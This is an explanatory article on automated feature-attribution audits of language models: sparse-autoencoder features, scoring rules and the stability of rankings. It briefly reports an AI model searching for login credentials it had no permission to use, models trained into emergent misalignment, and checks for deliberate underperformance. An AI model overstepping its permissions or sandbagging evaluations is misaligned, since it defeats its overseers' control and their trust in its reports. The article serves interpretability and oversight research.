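# The validity of automated feature-attribution audits of language models

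## What is a feature-attribution audit, and what does it claim?

A feature-attribution audit is an attempt to explain a language model's behaviour from the activity inside the model. The auditor picks a behaviour, such as flattering the user or giving dangerous advice, and scores many thousands of internal components, called features, by how much each appears to contribute to it. The highest-scoring features, each with a short written label, form the proposed explanation. In an automated audit, a program computes the scores, and a second language model writes the labels and often grades the results.

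Companies already use these methods on the models they release. Anthropic used them in the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Demand for such work has grown since. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models to present-day safety problems, partly because misbehaviour by deployed systems had created a need for root-cause analysis.

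Researchers use "attribution" for three different exercises. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tracing an output to parts of the input, to examples in the training data, and to components inside the model. It reserves "feature attribution" for the first, where a "feature" is a word in the prompt or a pixel in an image. Despite their name, the audits discussed here trace behaviour to internal components, so an auditor cannot infer from a high score which words in the prompt mattered.

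### From text to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own output to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, examined open models of seven to nine billion parameters, in which each list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. These lists carry rich information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand the raw numbers.

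Early researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single computing unit within a layer, and it adds one fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Many neurons, however, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and an auditor has to find these directions before interpreting the network. Cammarata now disputes this account, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also hold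 that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Most of the audits below nevertheless rely on the tool that superposition inspired.

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that are not. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total amount of activity, which pushes the network to explain each vector with as few active units as it can. The result is a decomposition of each activation vector x:

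x = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + ε(x)

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, which researchers call a feature. The number fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is on this token, and the feature "fires" when fᵢ(x) is above zero. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The full set of directions is the dictionary. OpenAI calls the features "SAE latents".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired. One feature in the largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

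The dictionaries were also incomplete. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. An auditor who ranks only features cannot find a cause that lies in the error term. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) score the error term alongside the features, which at least shows how much of a behaviour the dictionary fails to cover.

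Researchers test what a feature does mainly through ablation and steering. They use ablation to find what a feature contributed to something the model did. They set the feature's activity to zero, or to its average over many texts, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how the output changes. Using the average removes only what is unusual about the feature's activity on that prompt. Steering tests what the feature can make the model do, sometimes at activity levels that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers add or subtract the feature's direction while the model generates text, and compare the result with what the model writes without the change. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activity, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

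### The audit as a pipeline

An OpenAI study, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), illustrates the whole procedure. It investigated a model further trained on inaccurate health information. This training led to misconduct on many subjects well beyond health, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment.

The auditor has to define the behaviour being audited by turning a word like "misaligned" into something a grader can recognise. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had GPT-5 apply a written rubric when they tested their features. The rubric determines which behaviour the audit explains, so a rubric that mixes rudeness with sabotage will produce a ranking that mixes them too.

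A feature-attribution audit uses a set of prompts and completions, the texts a model produces in response to prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for prompts that sometimes drew an acceptable answer and sometimes a misaligned one, and sampled the model until they had 35 pairs of such answers, each pair to the same prompt. Pairing keeps the subject matter the same, so features for medicine, say, don't fill the list just because the bad answers happened to be about medicine. But a prompt on which the model always misbehaves yields no pair, so the sample excludes the most consistent misbehaviour. The researchers also argue for using completions written by the audited model, because the aim is to find what produced this model's behaviour, and text from elsewhere is not an instance of it.

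The auditor then runs the texts through the model and records the feature activations, which requires choosing a layer, the token positions to include, and a dictionary of features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a middle layer, averaged activations over the prompt's tokens, and typically used a dictionary of about two million features. The choice of layer can determine which features the audit finds. For some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found only features that described the input or the upcoming output, and they suspected that the interesting computation had happened before or after the one layer they examined.

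An audit can score features by comparing how strongly each one activates on texts with and without the behaviour. This takes less compute than attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would have changed without the feature's activity. Attribution estimates this change because calculating it exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of two million features.

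Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by the difference in attribution between the misaligned and the acceptable answers, and kept the top 100. The auditor chooses both how many features to keep and which end of the ranking to take them from. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* ranked features by change in activity and found features at the bottom whose activity had dropped in the misaligned models. Reactivating several of these features, which an audit of only the top of the list would have missed, made the models behave better.

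Nobody can read two million features by hand, so a language model labels them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that runs ten million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature fires. The pipeline then gives 40 short passages that activate a feature to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, which proposes a description. To test the description, a model uses it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. The process costs around $200 per million features. The choice of passages affects the label. Using only the strongest examples tends to give a description that is clear but too narrow, while using examples spread evenly over the whole range of activity can give one too broad to be informative.

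Most labels of this kind describe the text that activates a feature, which can differ from the feature's effect on the output. In the emergent-misalignment audit, GPT-5 summarised the passages that most activated the top feature as "long-form political argumentation", but it described text the model wrote when steered with that feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing labelled the feature "provocative". If they had relied on the passages alone, they might have attributed the misalignment to political debate. Wu and Che treat every automatic name as a hypothesis and test it with fresh examples, altered prompts and interventions.

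Some audits stop at a list of labelled features, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing also steered with each of their 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the outputs. Steering adds more settings, most importantly its strength. In the work on helpful-assistant features, OpenAI set the strength to 0.4 times the typical size of the residual-stream vector and steered at every token. Wu and Che want the final report to include more, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs the audited model's activations. They count an intervention as effective only if it reduces the problem without changing unrelated behaviour.

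### Four claims from one list

Suppose an audit ranks a feature labelled "deception" first. A reader might conclude that the feature is active when the model deceives, that it causes the deception, that it would also cause deception in other circumstances, or that the model is misaligned. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence than the one before it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) supply much of the reasoning in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation establishes associations, and intervention establishes the average effect of a change over the cases tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single past event, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request had one activation been different. Evidence from a lower level of the hierarchy does not support a claim at a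 higher one. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary and do not regard the findings themselves as unreliable. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" sound causal even when the writer does not intend a causal claim.

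**The feature accompanies the behaviour.** Showing this requires comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that do not, preferably texts that were not used to select the feature. Even this modest claim can be wrong, because a feature can be active when the model is only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Anthropic had to discard whole groups of transcripts for this reason when it searched training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for unusually strong activity in features such as deception. Wu and Che's rule for their own audits is that "Prompt-active alone is not enough."

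**The feature causes the behaviour.** Something earlier in the network may drive both the feature and the behaviour, so that they rise and fall together but removing the feature changes nothing. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, and noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs. They then forced the feature on while the model read correct code, and the model produced a made-up error message. The second experiment is the causal evidence. Strong activity alone is poor evidence of causation. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation had the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious step on the way to "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activity. An attribution score is better evidence than activity because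 it estimates the result of an ablation, but it remains a prediction until someone performs the ablation.

**The feature causes it across situations.** This claim needs repeated interventions on new prompts and tasks and at several strengths, because an intervention shows an effect only on the prompts the researchers tried. When Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature had little effect, because answering no longer required identifying the state. Effects on misaligned behaviour also vary by setting. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was hunting for login credentials it had no permission to use. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the search largely stopped, often because the model refused outright. In other settings, moderately amplifying such features made misaligned actions more likely. An average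 over many interventions may therefore hide opposite effects.

A feature-attribution audit does not establish whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. The audit's ranked list covers one behaviour, usually at one layer and through one dictionary. An alarming label at the top does not prove misalignment. Templeton and colleagues found that questions to Claude about itself activated features related to dangerous AI, but they warned against inferring malicious goals, because the model might use such a feature to explain that its training made it harmless. They also distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A reassuring list is even weaker evidence, because the dictionary may have no feature for a rare disposition that the auditor fears. Dictionaries can lack features even for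 knowledge the model has shown. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

Developers use such analyses as one source of evidence among several when judging alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its examination of model internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", beside a check for deliberate underperformance on capability tests. Under that heading, the internal evidence serves to test how far the behavioural results can be trusted.

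## How do the tools score and rank features?

An audit gives each feature a single score and ranks the features by it. Some scoring rules measure how active a feature was, while others estimate how much the output depended on it. The two kinds of rules can rank quite different features highest on the same texts.

### Comparing activity

The simplest rule subtracts a feature's average activity f on ordinary texts from its average activity on texts that show the behaviour:

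activation difference = (mean of f on behaviour texts) − (mean of f on other texts)

The score shows where the feature fires more. An auditor can also compare two models, as OpenAI did in its earlier work on emergent misalignment, but that requires a closely related model without the behaviour.

Raw differences favour features with large numbers. Suppose one feature rises from 10 to 12 on the behaviour texts but typically varies by 8 from text to text, while another rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and typically varies by 0.25. The raw difference puts the feature with the rise of 2 first, although that rise is small beside its ordinary variation. Cohen's d, the standardised difference, divides by the pooled standard deviation s:

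Cohen's d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the two sets, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations within them. Cohen's d measures how cleanly a feature separates the two sets. The feature that rose by 2 now scores 0.25, and the one that rose by 0.5 scores 2.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this rule to look for features of reasoning. They took each feature's highest activity in a text, which makes the score less sensitive to the text's length and to repeated words, and kept the 100 features with the largest d. They were concerned that a feature for the word "wait" could score as well as a feature for reasoning, because written-out reasoning contains more words like "wait" and "let" than a direct answer does. They also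 argue that sparse autoencoders make this more likely. In their simplified mathematical model, a recurring word occupies one strong direction, which can be represented with little total activity. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text across many weak directions, which the autoencoder's penalty on total activity suppresses.

A more basic difficulty is that scores based on activity can't distinguish two features that always fire together and equally strongly, even if the model's output depends on only one of them. The scores therefore can't show which feature would change the output if it were removed. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* From ordinary texts, we can learn how the output responds only to the combinations of activity that occur in them. An intervention usually creates a combination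 that doesn't occur, and then we can't determine the size of its effect, or even the sign, from the observed activity and outputs.

They illustrate the point with Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical ranking based on activity put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after their main analysis, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

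### From ablation to attribution

An auditor can ablate a feature to find out what it contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing derive their attribution score by approximating the exact effect of an ablation.

Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt (the x of the earlier equation), and let d be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product a·d measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Let ā be the average activation vector over a large collection of prompts. Finally, let L be the loss on the completion under study, which is low when the model considers that completion likely. Mean ablation replaces a·d with its average value ā·d, and the exact change in loss is:

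ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(unchanged)

A positive ΔL means that the completion became less likely, so the feature had been promoting it.

The approximation needs a distance and a slope. The replacement moves the activation vector along d by ā·d − a·d, which equals −(a − ā)·d. The slope comes from the gradient g, a list of how fast the loss changes as each entry of a changes. Along the direction d, the loss changes at the rate g·d. A first-order Taylor approximation treats the loss as a straight line over the whole distance, so the change is the slope times the distance:

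ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

This is the attribution score. It is exact when the slope stays the same all the way from a·d to ā·d.

Attribution takes less computation than exact ablation because g does not depend on the feature. For the 35 pairs of completions and two million features in the emergent-misalignment audit, exact ablation would have taken about 140 million forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), even with each feature ablated at all tokens at once. Attribution needs only one forward pass and one backward pass per completion, or 70 of each, to compute g at every token. Scoring a feature then takes two dot products and a multiplication.

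For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing ignore the encoder and use the projection a·d in their formula in place of the feature's activity f. Two million directions can't all be perpendicular in a space with far fewer dimensions, so a feature that never fired can still have a non-zero projection and receive a score. Marks and colleagues avoid this by using f itself. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also uses f. It adds the autoencoder's reconstruction to the model's activations and subtracts a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two cancel, so the model's output is unchanged, but the backward pass runs through the features.

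Three invented features show how much the rules can differ. The baseline here is 0, so the attribution score is minus the gradient times the activity.

| Feature | Activity | Loss gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | −0.02 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Ranking by activity puts B first, although the output hardly depends on B. Ranking by attribution puts A first. Ranking by the gradient alone puts C first, because turning C up would promote the completion most strongly, but C was inactive and so contributed nothing to this completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient for finding features to steer with, and attribution for finding what caused a completion.

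The formulas in Guo and colleagues make the relationship between these scores plain. To first order, the effect of any intervention on the loss is the slope times the distance moved:

- steering by an amount s: s(g·d)
- setting the feature to zero: −f(g·d)
- setting it to its average f̄: −(f − f̄)(g·d)

Measuring a feature's activation from zero rather than from its average can change the ranking. Suppose a feature's activation is near 5 on all text and 5.5 on the prompt in question, with a gradient of −0.4. Measured from zero, the feature scores 2.2. Measured from its average, it scores 0.2. The first score includes what the feature does on every other text, which an auditor usually wants to leave out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs, concludes that every such method depends on choices of this kind and asks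 researchers to report them.

### Where the method came from

Researchers multiplied gradients by activations long before sparse autoencoders. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe activity, and activity times gradient, as the usual proxies for a neuron's importance. They argue that both have weaknesses. In many networks a neuron's activity is never negative, so activity alone can't distinguish a neuron that promotes an output from one that suppresses it.

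For language models, gradient-based scoring grew out of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activity with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that change. A related method, edge attribution patching, scores the connections between components. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it needs a small constant number of passes instead of one forward pass per connection.

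Marks and colleagues applied the shortcut to sparse-autoencoder features in 2024, using Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They gave the model pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". Each feature's score estimated how that preference would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt. They kept every feature whose score exceeded a threshold in absolute value, then scored the connections between those features and called the resulting graph a sparse feature circuit. For sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, a threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes, some of which were error terms. The OpenAI audit is simpler because it scores features at a single layer and leaves out the connections.

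### One score from many texts

The formula scores one feature at one token of one prompt, but a ranking requires one score per feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the acceptable completion from the score for the misaligned one, and average the result over all pairs. Averaging reduces noise from particular words and prompts, and subtracting removes much of what the two completions share.

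The attribution difference in their subtraction comes entirely from the gradients. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows, and the term (a − ā)·d is identical for both completions. An activation difference measured at the same tokens would be exactly zero for every feature. A high score in this design therefore means that the feature was already active in the prompt and that the model's choice between the two answers was sensitive to it. A feature that became active only while the model was writing its answer cannot show up.

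A feature's score also depends on whether its activity and gradient are multiplied before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose a feature fires at 10 on one prompt in ten, where the gradient is −0.5, and is silent on the others, where the gradient is 0. Multiplying on each prompt and then averaging gives a score of magnitude 0.5. Averaging the activity and the gradient separately and then multiplying gives 0.05, which would rank the feature too low if it fires rarely but matters when it does.

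Other projects aggregate scores differently. Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate when all the prompts follow one template, and otherwise sum the scores over tokens. A sum preserves a strong effect at a single token, which an average over a long prompt would dilute. Positive and negative scores can also cancel in an average, so a feature that promotes the behaviour on half the prompts and suppresses it on the other half ends up near zero. *SCALAR* (2025), which scores connections between features in toy models, takes the root mean square over 576 sampled activations. This prevents cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

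### Where the straight line fails

Attribution goes wrong when the slope changes between the feature's actual value and the baseline. Suppose the loss is −min(f, 1), where f is the feature's activity, so activity makes the completion more likely up to 1 and has no further effect beyond that. At f = 3 the slope is 0, so the attribution score is 0. Yet setting the feature to zero raises the loss by 1, from −1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. An audit would discard the feature even though the output depended on it.

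The estimate can also be too high, as Dhamdhere and colleagues warned. If the loss is −max(f − 1, 0) and f = 1.1, the slope is −1 and the attribution score is 1.1. Ablating the feature raises the loss by only 0.1, because the feature has no effect on the loss until its activity exceeds 1.

Integrated gradients fixes both errors by using the average slope along the way in place of the slope at the end. With baseline f₀, the score is:

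−(f − f₀) × (average of ∂L/∂f between f₀ and f)

In the saturation example, the slope is −1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 3. The average slope is −1/3, and multiplying it by −3 gives 1, the true effect. In the overshoot example, the same calculation gives 0.1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for scoring inputs such as pixels. One attraction was completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline.

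In practice, the tools average the slope over a handful of points. Marks and colleagues used ten, starting at the baseline. In the saturation example, four of these points fall below 1, which gives a score of 1.2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the slope at the middle of each step instead of at one end, which gives 0.9. This improves accuracy without extra computation, and for smooth functions the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

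Whether an audit needs integrated gradients, which takes more compute than plain attribution, depends on the layer and the size of the intervention. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 prompts and found plain attribution generally accurate, except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects. They used integrated gradients anyway because their model was small. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, attribution predicted the direction of a steering effect for nearly all features when the steering was about as strong as the feature's highest observed activity. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. Strong steering is therefore a poor way to check attribution scores, and a high score doesn't reliably predict its effects.

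In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a correction that takes less compute. They use one additional backward pass to estimate how much the slope is changing, and add that second-order term to the score. If the ratio of this term to the original score is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. An auditor can compute the ratio for every component and correct only those with a high ratio. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component, which explains why earlier corrections based on the component's own curvature did little. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama 3.1 8B. A five-step version of their correction reduced the error on that model by up to 82%.

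This is promising but untested for audits of features. Zhang and Wang worked mainly with components such as neurons and attention heads, and they note that a sparse autoencoder's encoder adds curvature they did not measure. A single correction also doesn't help where the slope is zero and isn't changing, as at f = 3 in the saturation example, because the second-order term is zero too. Their procedure flags such a component because it treats a score of exactly zero as unreliable, but correcting the score requires the version with several steps.

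### Conductance and the order of the list

Integrated gradients doesn't specify what should change from the baseline to the actual value. Marks and colleagues change the features themselves. *Beyond Patching* describes a version for connections that changes the model's input, gradually turning the contrasting prompt into the actual one and recording gradients along the way. As the input changes evenly, a feature inside the network may barely change at first and then rise sharply near the end.

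Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes this into account. Divide the input's journey into K steps, and let M be the output being explained:

- integrated gradients: (total change in f) × (sum of the K slopes ∂M/∂f) / K
- conductance: sum over the steps of (slope ∂M/∂f) × (change in f during that step)

Integrated gradients weights every slope equally, whereas conductance weights each slope by how far the feature moved while that slope applied. Conductance measures how much of the output's change passed through the feature. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that conductance equals integrated gradients taken along the path the hidden neurons actually follow, and that calculating it this way takes less computation.

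Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that the weighting can decide which component ranks first. They consider an output that is a sum of separate branches, each depending on one component. A scoring method preserves order if the branch whose patching would change the output more always gets the larger score, ignoring sign. Conductance preserves order, but integrated gradients does not. In a sum, the slope for each branch depends only on that branch, so conductance, which adds up slope times movement, exactly equals the branch's own change.

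Their counterexample for integrated gradients has two branches and an input that moves from 0 to 3. Branch 1 moves unevenly:

| Input moves from | Component 1 rises by | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Component 1 makes most of its movement while it has no effect, so it changes the output by only 2/3. Component 2 rises steadily by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3 and changes the output by 1. Conductance returns exactly 2/3 and 1. Integrated gradients multiplies component 1's total rise of 5/3 by its average slope of 2/3, which gives 10/9, and gives component 2 a score of 1. The less important component comes first. (Wu and colleagues print 10/3 and 3, having dropped a factor of 1/3 from both, which leaves the order the same.)

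The theorem covers sums of components, but real networks also combine components in other ways. The experiments concern connections between components, where conductance selected circuits at least as stable as those from integrated gradients. The theorem is also not a reason to doubt an audit that moves a feature in a straight line from its baseline, because the feature then changes by the same amount at every step and the two formulas agree.

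Conductance did worse than gradient times activity in one comparison. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the methods on Inception, an image-recognition network, by removing groups of neurons called filters one at a time for 100 images. The scores' correlation with the measured effect was 0.07 for activity, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activity. The researchers had expected gradient times activity to do well, because removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient, but that resemblance does not explain activity's near-zero correlation.

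### Shapley values

Ablating one feature at a time can mislead when features back each other up. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one changes nothing, because the other takes over, so ablation gives both a score of zero. The attribution score has the same weakness, since it estimates the result of such an ablation. Integrated gradients and conductance can share the credit between the two features if both move from the baseline together, because the scores then add up to the whole change in output. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, share it by asking what a feature adds on average when features join one by one in random order. For n features, the formula is:

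φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|!(n − |S|−1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. Each of the two backup features contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each scores 1/2. If a behaviour instead needs both features, removing either one lowers the output by the full 1, so the ablation scores add up to 2, while the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. Shapley values therefore divide the credit among features and do not measure what would happen if an auditor removed one.

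The auditor must also decide how to treat absent features when computing v(S). Sarpong and Commey explain that the auditor can set an absent feature to a fixed reference value, average over values drawn without regard to the features that are present, or average over the values it tends to take given those features. The two averages agree in general only when the features are independent, but features in a dictionary often fire together.

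The main obstacle to calculating exact Shapley values is the amount of computation. With 300 active features there are more than 10⁹⁰ possible sets, so software packages such as SHAP rely on approximations or special cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to features of GPT-2 Small, but to explain the output of a simple classifier trained on the features' activity, not of GPT-2 itself. When that classifier was linear, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation gave identical scores, because each reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. If these methods disagree while using the same baseline, the function being explained must be nonlinear, and the auditor has a reason to check the top features by ablation.

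## Does the ranking survive a change of prompts or sampling settings?

A feature's score depends on the texts as well as the formula. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked two million features using 35 pairs of answers. Other researchers applying the same formula to the same model would have chosen different prompts and sampled different answers, so their top 100 would have differed somewhat. A small difference would matter little, but if the two lists had almost nothing in common, each would reflect its sample of texts more than it reflected the model.

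Most measurements of this problem come from research on circuits, in which researchers score the connections between a model's components and keep the highest-scoring ones. Direct tests on features are rarer.

### Measuring the overlap between two lists

The standard measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

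J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no features. Two top-100 lists that share 80 features contain 120 different features between them, so their index is 80/120, or 0.67. Two top-100 lists with an index of 0.5 share about 67 features.

The index does not account for the order within each list, so losing the first feature lowers it no more than losing the hundredth. It also depends on the sizes of the lists. If all 10 features in one list appear in another list of 28, the index is only 10/28, or 0.36.

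Researchers use bootstrap resampling to measure how much a list depends on the particular prompts in the sample. From a dataset of n prompts, they draw n at random with replacement and rerun the whole ranking on the new dataset. They repeat this many times and average the Jaccard index over all pairs of lists. With 35 prompts, each resampled dataset contains about 22 of the originals, some of them more than once. The bootstrap estimates how much the list would change if the auditor collected new prompts of the same kind, but not how it would change with a kind of prompt that the original dataset lacked.

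### How much scores vary from prompt to prompt

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applied these tools to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions, on three standard tasks. In the names task, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". In the verb task, it has to choose a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and in the year task, it has to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

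The researchers first measured exact effects by activation patching on each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Better measurement can't remove this variation, because the connection matters more on some prompts than on others. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

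Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but perhaps not enough to rank the features correctly. Suppose two features have true average scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and each score varies across prompts with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Over 35 prompts, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of √((1.0² + 0.9²)/35), or about 0.23, which is more than twice the true difference. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the auditor will rank the weaker feature first about one time in three. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about one time in a hundred. These mistakes matter most near the cutoff, where a small change in score determines whether a feature is listed.

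Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and reran the whole search for a circuit each time. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, or about 89% of connections shared.

The two averages don't cover the same experiments, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task. On the five combinations of model and task that both averages cover, the bootstrap figure drops to 0.43:

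| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset, same source | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while the selection of individual connections is sensitive to sampling noise. The figures support this only weakly. On the names task, the Llama circuits from the bootstrap runs disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, compared with 16 to 18% for the circuits from paraphrased prompts. That gap is so large that the runs probably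 differed in more than the wording. The highest bootstrap figure, 1.00 for GPT-2 small on the verb task, is also less impressive than it looks, because that circuit had only one connection.

Changing the method can replace nearly all the connections in a circuit. On the year task in the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues changed both how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for a removed connection's activity. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the names task, two variants of the gradient method gave circuits of six and nine connections that shared one, an index of 0.071.

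These circuits may have been too small to do much. On each of the two tasks, the five circuits that the researchers built with the same kind of replacement contained different connections but had identical error rates, 0.20 for years and 0.69 for names. If a circuit of three connections does exactly as well as one of twelve, neither set can be contributing much, and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. An auditor who keeps very few features also risks choosing them almost arbitrarily.

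The results were more encouraging for GPT-2 small on the year task. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 92%. Changing the settings changed much of the list, but a core of connections recurred. Publishing such frequencies would let readers of an audit distinguish features that nearly always appear from those that appeared once. Méloux and colleagues also tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap index exceeds 0.8, a level that only the single-connection circuit reached in their experiments.

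### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu and colleagues' results on rewording at first appear to show the opposite. They used conductance to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written from different templates for one task. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, though circuits within each group overlapped heavily. Circuits also differed between templates on the names and year tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

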